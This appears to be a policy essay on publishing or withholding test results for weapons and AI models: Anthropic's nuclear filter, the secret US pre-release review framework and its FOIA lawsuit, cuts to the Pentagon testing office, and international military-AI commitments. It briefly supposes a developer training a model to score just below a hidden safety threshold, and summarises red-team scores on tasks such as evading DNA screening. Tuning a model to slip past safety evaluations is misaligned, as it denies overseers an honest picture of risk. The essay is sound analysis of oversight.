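Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, questioned whether the filter was needed. She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the filter is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. She called the company's promise a magic trick and security theater, according to AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*. Her argument is strong if the danger lies only in secrets, but weaker if a model can help by assembling public material or correcting a beginner's mistakes.

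NNSA's red-teaming may well have produced evidence on this point. Publishing it would be awkward, because a finding that the model helps would alert anyone seeking a bomb. As with DARPA's dogfights, if the agency released only good results, people would take silence as a sign of a bad one. The agency could instead publish the same facts after every test, whatever the result: the model version, the number of experts and hours, and whether the company made changes before release.

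A company can publish much about its tests without releasing the questions, as Anthropic has done for tests related to biological and chemical weapons. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document on the model's abilities and safeguards, Anthropic named the versions it tested and set numerical thresholds for a notable score.

| Test | Notable score | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
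| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | All five criteria met for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | One of 10 pathogens |

Anthropic also published a scale from 0 to 4 for how much the model helps an expert. Two chemists rated the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The company disclosed that it is increasingly unsure whether the DNA test predicts anything real. Anthropic is still judging its own product, although outside organizations built several of the tests. The summary of findings covers chemical and biological weapons and the risks of autonomous AI, but not nuclear weapons.

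In March 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that President Trump had told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology. It is unclear whether NNSA's nuclear-risk tests continued, but by May Anthropic had renegotiated a testing agreement with a different agency.

### Secret rules for testing before release

That agency was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian unit of the Commerce Department that evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI also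 published information about models' abilities.

CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June, after officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to halt them while the government carried out a new executive order. The unit continued testing internally. This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times.

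Under the order, companies may voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them. According to Mondaq, the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, though companies may find it risky not to take part.

The administration finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August but kept it private. The Next Web reported that an official said the document was unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Most of what is public about the arrangement has come from leaks, companies and a lawsuit.

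| Subject | What is public | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| The document | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", seven pages, dated July 31, 2026 | The government's list of withheld records |
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but not open ones | Sources who spoke to Axios |
| Exact threshold | Classified, and shared with developers "as appropriate" | The Next Web |
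| Tests | There are benchmarks for cyber abilities, but they are classified | The Next Web |
| Companies reviewed | OpenAI submitted its Astra model | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |
| Trusted partners | Officials named them in messages to AI labs | The government's list |
| Results | None | |

The definition of a covered model comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), whose sources also said that the framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art". Altman called OpenAI's review "productive", which doesn't show whether the reviewers found a problem. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or even confirm that a review took place.

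### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get them first, without any legislation authorizing it.

The first response was 132 pages from the White House science office, nearly all redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved. On October 30 the government withheld everything else it had found, 30 records totaling 60 pages, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The best public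 guide to the arrangement is the accompanying index, which describes each withheld record. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index's contents.

Twenty-eight of the records are messages telling AI labs which trusted partners may use a model early. The government has a reasonable case for withholding them. It said that the names come from confidential customer lists and that an attacker might target companies that already have a powerful model.

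The case for withholding the framework itself is harder to follow. In August the official described it as unclassified, but in October the government relied partly on the exemption for national security secrets, which applies only to properly classified information. It wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", close to the "exceptionally grave damage" that defines Top Secret. Perhaps someone classified the document in between, or the official was mistaken. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by early November.

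The government also withheld a draft executive order from May, the only record it identified as covering the framework's legal authority. It cited the privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice rather than security. Knowing which law the White House relies on would help the companies under review but would not help a rival state.

The government said it could not usefully separate any passage for release, even from the seven-page framework. The redacted F-35 report, by comparison, still includes the number of trials and the forces involved.

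### What could the government publish?

*The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that a government evaluation is supposed to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims. Outsiders can't judge that opinion without knowing who the evaluators are or what they look for. The commentary says some test details should stay secret because attackers could use them, but that there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria.

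This argument is mostly persuasive, but secret testing can still make a model safer if the reviewers find a flaw and the company fixes it, even though the public gets no assurance. An exact threshold could also be worth hiding, because a developer who knew it might train a model to score just below it. Neither point justifies withholding a plain description of which kinds of model the framework covers.

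Secret rules also keep a lab from knowing whether a rival got easier treatment. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs are unhappy with the arrangement and that critics fear Washington is quietly deciding who gets a head start.

The government could publish yearly figures, at almost no risk, on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took, and how many reviews led to changes before release. The Commerce Department already released a similar figure in May, when it reported more than 40 assessments. If 40 reviews led to no changes, that would suggest either that the models were very safe or that the tests were undemanding, and outsiders could ask which was true.

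A separate agreement between the White House and AI companies may provide some outside checking. On December 3 the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among the companies that met with officials that day. CNA's report mentions no plan to publish what the auditors find.

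## Cuts to the testing office and waivers of test rules

The Pentagon's testing office lost most of its staff in 2025 but continued to publish. CAISI had to stop publishing in 2026, although it continued testing.

A public summary is only as reliable as the office that writes it, because readers can't see the data. The office needs independence to report bad results. To find them, it needs the capacity to test well, which means enough people who understand the weapon, time to watch the trials, and access to the data. An office that loses capacity can lose independence too, since the easiest way to fill a report is to copy what the services supply, as the understaffed office did in the 1980s. Readers can't tell from the words "testing was adequate" whether the official watched the trial or only read the Army's account of it.

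### The order of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the testing office to drop any function that was redundant or that no law required. His order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), limited the office to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. It gave officials seven days to notify the people who would lose their jobs and to end the contracts of outside analysts. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year, which Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) said was almost 80 percent of the testing office's budget.

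He cited duplication and speed, writing that the office's extra functions affected the department's ability to get the best systems to troops quickly. The services have their own operational test agencies, so much of the office's work is checking tests that those agencies have run. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary and former chief weapons buyer for the Pentagon, partly agreed. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025), he called the office valuable but burdensome and said that scaling it back might make some sense because its scope had grown.

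Other former officials objected more strongly. Robert Behler, Director in the first Trump administration, said the cuts would prevent the office from meeting its obligations to Congress, according to CBS News. Greg Zacharias, its chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, predicted that it would "unquestionably fail". William LaPlante, the chief weapons buyer under President Biden, said that the Air Force's own testers might lack the clout to get a problem fixed, and that the people who build a weapon may not admit that they tested it badly. This is a good answer to the complaint about duplication, because any auditor repeats part of someone else's work.

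The motive for the order to cut the office is also disputed. Bertrand, in *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*, reported that the office had put Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield, on its oversight list at the end of April. Days later the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, asked for a meeting. Senator Jack Reed said the order "appears retaliatory", while a Pentagon spokesman said it had nothing to do with Golden Dome. The timing is suggestive, but the account of it comes from unnamed officials. If the aim was to stop the office from criticizing missile defense testing, the order failed, because the office did so again in its next annual report.

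### What the auditors found

Congress asked GAO to review the reorganization, and GAO published its findings on June 30, 2026. The table gives the authorized civilian posts from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), with totals added.

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
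| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

*Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that GAO gave a higher starting figure elsewhere in the review, of 126 authorized posts, 106 of them filled. The higher figure may include posts in units the office abolished, such as the two directorates it closed, but this is a guess. The net cut by January 2026 was about half if the office started with 89 posts, and nearly two-thirds if it started with 126.

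The cyber program got back to nine of its ten posts, but the land warfare unit had only five of its original 19.

The oversight list also shrank. It held 237 programs in fiscal 2021, 243 in 2022, 266 in 2023, 265 in 2024 and 173 in 2025. But the four warfare units went from 62 posts in May 2025 to 28 in January 2026, so the average rose from roughly four programs per post to six. This is only a rough guide to workload, because a large missile program takes far more work than a radio.

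Programs left the list for several reasons, according to Military Times (2026). Some had completed testing, some had been canceled or merged with other programs, and some no longer needed oversight in the office's judgment. Outsiders lose little when testing is complete or a program is canceled or merged, but they may lose more when the office decides to end its oversight.

The remaining action officers, the staff who assess individual programs, told GAO they had been given more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. One gap was in electronic warfare, where the limits of the test ranges make results harder to judge.

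The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, manages the Pentagon's raw test data and supplied many of the office's analysts. When its contract work stopped, the office's action officers had trouble getting the data for about two months. They also had less secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified testing.

The abolition of the senior deputy directors matters more for the office's independence. They had ranked roughly with two-star generals in dealings with the services. Action officers have taken on the deputies' work in addition to their own, and a general can more easily dismiss a mid-ranking civil servant who says that a test was not good enough.

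GAO reported a higher risk of weapons reaching troops with faults that the smaller office had missed, but it did not report a case of this happening. It based its finding largely on what the action officers said. They might exaggerate in the hope of getting colleagues back, but the counts of posts and programs, which come from the office's records, also suggest a higher risk.

### Fast-track and classified programs

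The services can buy some weapons through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, which skips many of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the testing office $10.6 million to oversee more of these programs. As of February 2026, the office's oversight list included 15 of about 110 such programs. Action officers told GAO they worried that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

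The strongest legal duties apply to "major defense acquisition programs". The Director may designate other programs as major but does not have to. An office that has lost half its posts is likely to cut its optional work first. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of fast-track and classified programs.

GAO reported in December 2025 that Pentagon test policies for major and fast-track programs largely omitted practices such as involving testers early. By August 2026 the Pentagon had not addressed any of the review's 13 recommendations, according to Warren's office.

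Classified programs are harder for outsiders to follow because the public oversight list omits them. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025) reports that the public list had 152 programs at the end of July 2025, down from 251 in May. Two months later, the office gave its total as 173. The extra 21 may be classified programs, or the office may have added programs in the meantime. If they are the classified programs, outsiders can work out how many there are by comparing the two totals.

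### What Congress added

Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reprints the changes. Section 904 did four things:

- It gave the Director access to the services' approved test plans and strategies in order to review them independently.
- It made the Secretary responsible for requesting enough money for the office to do its legal duties.
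- It allowed the Director to hire federally funded research centers to help plan tests, analyze data and draft reports, and told the Secretary to provide the funds.
- It barred the Secretary until September 30, 2027, from shrinking or transferring seven testing activities, including the Cyber Assessment Program, unless he sends Congress a plan and waits 30 days.

The access provision adds little, because the Director could already see any record she considered necessary. The provision on research centers matters more, since Hegseth had ended the office's contractor support. But Congress did not set a minimum number of staff or define "enough" money. The office had already returned to 45 civilian posts by September 2025, so section 904 did not cause that recovery.

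The Pentagon has since proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote to Hegseth in August 2026 that he was not meeting the new requirements. The office had also missed a 60-day deadline to tell Congress how the reorganization affected its testing work, and had still not done so in May 2026.

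In section 219 of the same act, Congress required the office to assess three programs in its annual report. One is the Joint Fires Network, and the office disclosed almost nothing about it in fiscal 2025. Congress did not specify how much of each assessment must be public.

### Who leads the office

Carroll Quade, previously the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, was the office's acting head from the day of Hegseth's order until March 2026. There is little sign that he went easy on his old Navy colleagues, since the fiscal 2025 report he signed sharply criticizes some Navy programs.

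Amy Henninger, who previously managed advanced computing research at the Department of Homeland Security, now leads the office. The Senate confirmed her in December 2025 in a 53–43 vote on a long list of nominees (Breaking Defense, *Senate confirms Coast Guard's new top admiral, other key DoD officials*, 2025). She took office on March 23, 2026 (DOT&E, *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*), ten days after the fiscal 2025 report went to Congress. The President can remove her but must tell Congress why.

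### The AI strategy of January 2026

Hegseth set a similar direction for AI in a memo of January 9, 2026 (Department of War (2026)). He listed test and evaluation, along with contracting, hiring and data sharing, among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". He told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements not set by statute.

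He also wanted the latest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

A reasonable argument for haste is that companies replace their models every few months, so a year-long trial would assess a model that nobody uses any more. Hegseth also asked for continuous field experiments, with user feedback within days, and for measures of how much the systems help missions. These could produce more evidence than a single formal test.

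But users report only the faults they notice, so an analyst who accepts a wrong label from Maven does not report it. Independent testers can find such errors with hidden test data, but 30 days leaves little time to collect that data, run the trials and study how people use the system.

The board can also apparently waive the Director's manual on testing AI, including its requirement for hidden test data, because the manual is department policy, not statute. This is awkward because the under secretary for research and engineering set up the board, and the Director is by law independent of the under secretary. The board has less to waive for language models, because the manual does not cover them.

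No list of the board's waivers appears to be public. The Director's annual report must assess the year's waivers of testing requirements, so it should eventually provide one public trace of them. The fiscal 2026 report will be the first to cover a period in which the board could act. An enemy would learn very little even from a count of waived test rules with the reasons for waiving them.

### Which duties survive a waiver

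The board cannot change duties that Congress wrote into law. PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reprints the section that lists most of them, and the rest are in nearby parts of Title 10.

- Before full production, a major weapon still needs a field test under a plan that the Director has approved, and the Director's report to Congress.
- The services must promptly send the office their operational test results, admit its observers, and open their records, including data on simulations.
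- The Director must monitor and review all operational testing in the department.
- The Director must still send Congress the annual report with its public version, and must answer requests from congressional committees.

These duties work better for conventional weapons than for AI. Congress can hold up production of a fighter jet until the tests are finished, but a language model that the Pentagon buys as a service has no production line and may never count as a major program. The Director must still review "all" operational testing, but has nothing to review if nobody runs an operational test.

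The law also can't guarantee that the office does its duties well, because 30 people can approve as many plans as 126 by reading less of each one.

### What a foreign reader could see

An official in another government who had only the fiscal 2025 report would have learned that the list was shorter and that an acting Director was in charge, but would have needed other sources for the rest.

| Change | Where an outsider could find it |
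|---|---|
| Oversight list down to 173 programs | The annual report, compared with earlier years |
| Acting head | His signature, "Director (PTDO)", which stands for "performing the duties of" |
| Which unclassified programs left the list | Public oversight lists from May and July 2025 |
| Why they left | A few entries in the annual report, and GAO in general terms |
| Civilian posts cut to 30 | Hegseth's published order |
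| Partial recovery to 45 posts | GAO |
| Disrupted access to test data, less secure workspace | GAO |
| Staff covering fields they did not know | GAO's interviews |
| Only 15 of about 110 fast-track programs overseen | GAO |
| Test rules waived by the board | Nowhere yet |

The official could easily have taken the shorter list for sensible pruning. The report's many unfavorable verdicts are good evidence that the office was still candid, and they might have reassured the official that it was as strict as ever. But they provide little evidence about its capacity after the cuts, because nearly eight months of the fiscal year had passed when Hegseth signed the order. The fiscal 2026 report will be the first to cover a full year of the smaller office's work.

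GAO could supply the missing information because it can interview the office's staff and read its records, and it does not report to the Secretary of Defense. Its review revealed very little about the weapons. The detail most useful to a rival is probably the shortage of electronic warfare experts, which suggests where American testing may miss faults.

On July 30, 2026, Henninger restricted access to 25 years of the annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Readers now need a Common Access Card, an identity card that the Pentagon issues after an FBI background check. At Henninger's nomination hearing a year earlier, Warren had asked her to promise that the reports would inform the public as much as possible. Henninger answered, "To the maximum extent possible."

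The department said that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Combining details does work, as the F-35's published readiness figures show. But foreign intelligence services had years to save the old reports. POGO found that anyone with the direct address could still open the files on August 17, and it has published its own archive. The restriction therefore probably hindered citizens and journalists more than rivals. The department's argument is stronger for reports it has not yet released.

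The department also said that "defence partners" keep their access, without making clear whether that includes allied governments.

The reports may still be available only to people with the card. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) described the restriction as still in force at the end of August, and no reversal seems to have been reported since. A version of the office's web page, DOT&E's *Publications*, lists every report back to 2000. But its newest oversight list is dated July 2, 2026, so this version probably predates the removal and is poor evidence that the menu has returned.

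It is unclear whether future annual reports will be public, despite the laws on public versions and online posting. When Responsible Statecraft asked whether the reports would be available only on the restricted site, a Pentagon official did not clarify.

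## Sharing test information with other states

The Pentagon's testing office writes its reports for Congress and the Secretary, so foreign governments read them only incidentally. No government is known to have given another a summary of its military AI tests to reassure it. Allies may exchange such summaries in private, but there is no public sign that rivals do. States have agreed on many statements about testing military AI, and researchers have proposed ways to share testing methods, but very few of these agreements and proposals mention publishing test results.

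### What states have promised about testing

In 2023 the United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a set of voluntary commitments. By that November, 47 states had endorsed it, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023).

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a separate series of summits held in The Hague (2023), Seoul (2024) and A Coruña, Spain (February 2026). Each summit produced a voluntary text. The UN General Assembly also passed a resolution on military AI in December 2025, by 167 votes to 5.

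| Text | Testing | What states would share | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Rigorous testing for defined uses, throughout a system's life | "Appropriate information" on how they carry out the declaration | Endorsed |
| REAIM (2024), Seoul | More talks on measures such as rigorous test protocols | Good practices and lessons learned | Endorsed |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Testing is one stage in the life of an AI system | Their views, at informal talks in Geneva | Voted against |
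| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Robust testing, with each system tied to the uses it was tested for | Policies, oversight arrangements, and methods for legal reviews and risk assessment | Did not endorse |

None of these commitments requires a state to publish test results. Each government can decide what "appropriate information" means, and could probably meet that commitment by posting its AI policy online. States that endorse the declaration also agree to make their development methods, data sources and documentation transparent, but only to their own "relevant defense personnel".

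The A Coruña text is the most specific about sharing. It covers methods for legal reviews and risk assessment but does not mention test methods, and it applies only "where consistent with national security". A government could easily present a test summary as part of its "oversight arrangements", but none is required to.

Support for these texts has weakened among the largest military powers. China endorsed the text from The Hague but not the one from Seoul, which about 60 countries including the United States supported, according to Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. Only 35 of the 85 countries present in A Coruña signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 countries, including the United Kingdom but not the United States or China.

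The United States and Russia voted against the UN resolution (UN, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The Geneva talks it set up took place on June 15–17, 2026, without the United States. Participants discussed responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, but reached no consensus (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). In October, American diplomats said the UN was the wrong place to debate "superintelligence" in the military domain (PressAfrik, *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*). Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement to work on a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

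The government that has published test summaries the longest has therefore stayed away from the discussions where it could most easily have proposed them as a model. The next chance to do so outside the UN is a REAIM summit planned for Nairobi in April 2027.

### Proposals for exchanging test practices

Confidence-building measures are steps that states take to reduce the risk of war through misunderstanding, often by telling each other more about their forces. The idea entered diplomacy in the 1970s. In the Vienna Document of 1990, states in Europe's main security forum agreed to exchange military information every year and accept inspections.

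In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre similarly suggested that governments publish details of how they test military AI without revealing what the systems can do. They argued that if a military believes its rival is rushing AI into service, it may cut its own testing short to keep up, and the rival may then do the same. Evidence that the other side tests carefully would give both less reason to hurry.

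They compared their proposal to American policy on legal reviews of weapons. The United States urges other countries to review their weapons strictly but doesn't share its reviews of particular ones. The comparison also shows how far the proposal falls short of a test summary. The Pentagon has already published its manual and guidebooks on testing AI, so China can read the American rule on hidden test data but can't see whether anyone applied it to Maven. An entry like the invented one for the Gannet ship classifier would supply some of that evidence.

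Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged that a rival who learns to test better will also field better AI. They left open whether a rival's AI is more dangerous when it is reliable or when it is prone to accidents. The answer probably depends on what the AI is used for. A country's rivals would be safer if it tested its missile-warning software well, because that software might mistake a satellite launch for an attack. They have much less reason to help it test software that finds their tanks.

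The two authors also argued that public statements about testing would be more powerful if accompanied by major investment in the institutions that do the testing. Since May 2025 the Pentagon has instead cut its testing office, and foreign governments can read the order making the cuts.

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, asked diplomats what they would accept. At a workshop in May 2024, delegates from a range of countries scored 16 possible steps from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for likely impact. Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, reported these averages:

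| Step | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Publish best practices and lessons from AI testing | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Publish general information on how legal reviews of AI weapons work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Hold military-to-military talks on scenarios that might escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Set up a UN expert group on confidence-building for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Of the 16 steps, only two, both about national AI strategies, scored higher for acceptability than sharing test practices, but nine scored higher for impact. The delegates apparently thought that sharing practices would be easy but only moderately useful. They were less comfortable with publishing information about their own legal reviews, which suggests that a summary of a real test would be even harder to accept. The scores come from one workshop, and Puscas warned that a larger group might have answered differently.

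After nearly two years of meetings in an unofficial dialogue, experts from the United States, China, India and Europe agreed on 22 practices for testing military AI, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, recommends that states publish parts of their testing processes where security allows, including documentation standards, the criteria for deciding how rigorous a test must be, and the criteria for grading possible accidents.

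Publishing the criteria for rigor would be particularly useful. Readers can better interpret a verdict of "adequate" if they know the standard behind it, and a rival learns nothing about any one weapon from the standard. The experts did not propose publishing results. Their closest proposal was that governments consider setting standards for how much to disclose about a serious accident and its investigation. The experts were not negotiating for their governments, but the agreement shows that Chinese and American specialists can settle on the same language about testing.

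CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance* argues for using AI benchmarks (standard tests with comparable scores) in governing military AI. Two states that ran the same test would at least mean the same thing by "tested". But the scores would reveal how well a system performs, so the states could probably publish only that they ran the test, or that a system passed a fixed threshold.

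The Biological Weapons Convention shows how schemes that rely on states to describe their own activities can fail. Its members are supposed to submit forms about their activities, but Puscas reports that submissions have been scant and inconsistent, mainly because states were unwilling, though some lacked trained staff. She adds that states may submit wrong information by accident, because of haste or poor coordination between agencies. The American testing office, for example, counted its refused test plans differently in two parts of its fiscal 2025 summary, and a suspicious reader abroad could have taken the discrepancy for concealment.

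### When transparency defeats an agreement

Two states in an arms race could often both save money by agreeing to limits, but such agreements are rare. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this to the information an agreement requires.

Suppose two countries agree to keep no more than 100 missiles each. Each must see enough of the other's bases to notice 50 hidden extra missiles. But an inspector who visits every base also learns where the permitted missiles are, which would help in planning an attack. If catching a cheat requires more access than a country can safely allow, the deal fails even though both would benefit from it. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* describes the same problem as a trade-off between the good and bad effects of information. Coe and Vaynman's historical cases include Iraq's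 weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War and great-power competition before the Second World War.

Their argument applies especially strongly to military AI. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to defeat them, but one judging how well a government tested a ship classifier would want to know the conditions in which it failed, which an enemy would exploit. Civilian uses make the problem worse, a subject *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines for technology in general. For example, the Pentagon uses commercial language models, so a detailed account of their weaknesses would also put the companies' other customers at risk.

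A test summary is one of several things a government could offer, and each gives a rival a different mix of evidence and useful intelligence.

| Offer | What a rival could check | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A pledge to test rigorously | Nothing | Nothing |
| Test manuals and standards | Whether the rules are sound, but not whether anyone follows them | Ways to improve the rival's own testing |
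| A redacted summary for one system | Whether it fits with leaks, audits and later reports | Gaps in testing and broad kinds of fault |
| Full results, given in private | Whether the figures are consistent with each other | How to defeat the system |
| Foreign observers at the test | What the observers see | The same, as well as tactics |

A redacted summary falls in the middle of this scale. It is much safer to share than the full results, but it contains too little detail for a rival to detect determined cheating. If one country had agreed to scrap weapons in return for the other's careful testing, a summary would give the first country little protection.

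Countries don't have to give anything up in return for a test summary. Horowitz and Scharre warned that a country which holds back its own military AI because it trusts a code of conduct will be exposed if others cheat, but a country that reads a false summary and goes on planning as before loses very little. Summaries can therefore be worth exchanging even with too little proof for an arms treaty, although their effect will be correspondingly small. For instance, American admissions about missile defense do not seem to have reassured Russia or China much.

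Governments could also share fuller summaries with each other privately. Horowitz and Scharre point out that direct talks let a government address one audience, exchange questions and answers, and face less pressure to look strong in public. But if the Pentagon gave a summary to the Chinese military, it could hardly withhold the same document from American voters on the grounds that China might read it. Unless it had another reason to keep the summary from the public, it would have to give the rival only what was safe to publish. Allies can exchange summaries privately without this problem because they want to keep the same secrets from the same rivals.

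### What other countries publish

No other country publishes a well-known counterpart to the Pentagon's annual testing report. Some test findings from other countries do appear in the reports of auditors, parliaments and accident investigators, or in languages that few foreign analysts read.

Britain has published findings when a program went badly wrong. In December 2021, after a public controversy, the Ministry of Defence released a candid review of its Ajax armored vehicle, which had exposed soldiers to harmful noise and vibration during trials. Routine reports, by contrast, also cover weapons that nobody has complained about, which gives outsiders some idea of how a military usually tests. There is no well-known British summary of operational tests of a military AI system.

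Other American allies have made general commitments to testing. One aim of NATO's revised AI strategy is to hold all AI systems to a "verifiable" framework of testing and evaluation, according to Lawfare. Verification by other NATO members would provide assurance, but it would not require a public document.

China is not known to publish operational test findings for its weapons or its military AI. There are some signs of Chinese interest in reducing risk. For example, Chinese experts took part in the 22 practices, and in 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI. Neither involved an offer to share test information.

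Even if more countries published summaries, readers would have trouble comparing them. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, attributes uneven testing standards to differences in countries' technical abilities. One country might use "adequate" to describe a year of trials against realistic jammers, and another might use it for a week on an empty range. This is another reason to publish the criteria along with the verdict.

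The lack of counterparts also means that Chinese planners can learn from American admissions about gaps in test ranges, while American planners get nothing comparable back. Congress has good domestic reasons for wanting public reports anyway, but a Director could more easily defend them against the charge of helping rivals if the rivals published something too.

### Telling buyers about incomplete testing

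The United States already gives other governments one kind of test information when it sells them weapons. It used to require a special approval, known as a Yockey Waiver, to sell major equipment that had not sufficiently completed operational testing. *Incorporation of Policy Changes for Foreign Military Sales Approval Requirements* announced the end of this requirement. It was issued by the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which manages the government's foreign military sales. The American agency handling a sale must now tell the buyer about the risk and include a note in the letter of offer, which contains the terms of the sale.

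Suppose an ally wants to buy Gannet, the invented ship classifier, before its testing is complete. The public entry shows that the testers covered seven of nine planned conditions and did not test for poisoned training data. A note to the buyer would point out the same gaps. Unlike a rival who reads the public entry, the buyer could then use a confidentiality agreement to ask which two conditions were missing, fly Gannet over its own seas before paying, or wait a year to buy it.

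The buyer also knows that sellers want their products to look good, so the buyer can believe a warning that makes the sale harder. A rival state can't tell which way the Pentagon might mislead it, because the Pentagon might exaggerate a weapon's quality to deter an attack or exaggerate its faults to make an enemy careless. The rival therefore has reason to doubt both good and bad news.

Hiding a fault is also riskier for a seller. It pays only if the gain from hiding is greater than the chance of discovery multiplied by the loss that discovery would bring:

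gain > chance of discovery × loss

Suppose the seller would gain $50 million by hiding a fault and lose $400 million in later sales if the buyer found out. Hiding it pays only if the chance of discovery is below 50 ÷ 400, or 12.5 percent. A buyer's crews will use the equipment for years, so the chance is probably far higher. A rival will probably never operate the equipment and was not going to buy anything, so the seller has little to lose by deceiving it. In that case, the main restraint on the seller is the risk of exposure at home by auditors, legislators or its own staff.

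The sales rule gives the buyer less than a test summary would, because the buyer learns that testing is incomplete but not what the tests found. DSCA's short announcement doesn't give the wording of the note, so outsiders can't tell whether it describes "the risk" in a standard sentence or lists the untested conditions. A standard sentence would be little help, because it would be the same for a nearly finished test and one that had hardly started.

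Dropping the waiver also has drawbacks. Senior officials no longer have to decide whether each of these sales should go ahead, and the agency that gives the warning also handles the sale. A wealthy ally with its own test pilots can make up for this by asking hard questions, but a small country buying its first AI-enabled system may not know what to ask and would depend heavily on the agency's frankness.

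Buyers don't always get more than the public does. Britain flies the F-35, yet its defense department had not seen the American audit that the Pentagon withheld in June 2026. A buyer that wanted to rely on an American test summary would benefit from a contract that guarantees access to the full results and any later ones. This matters more for AI than for a missile, because the developer may send the buyer a retrained model every few months.

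## What the cases show about rigor and secrecy

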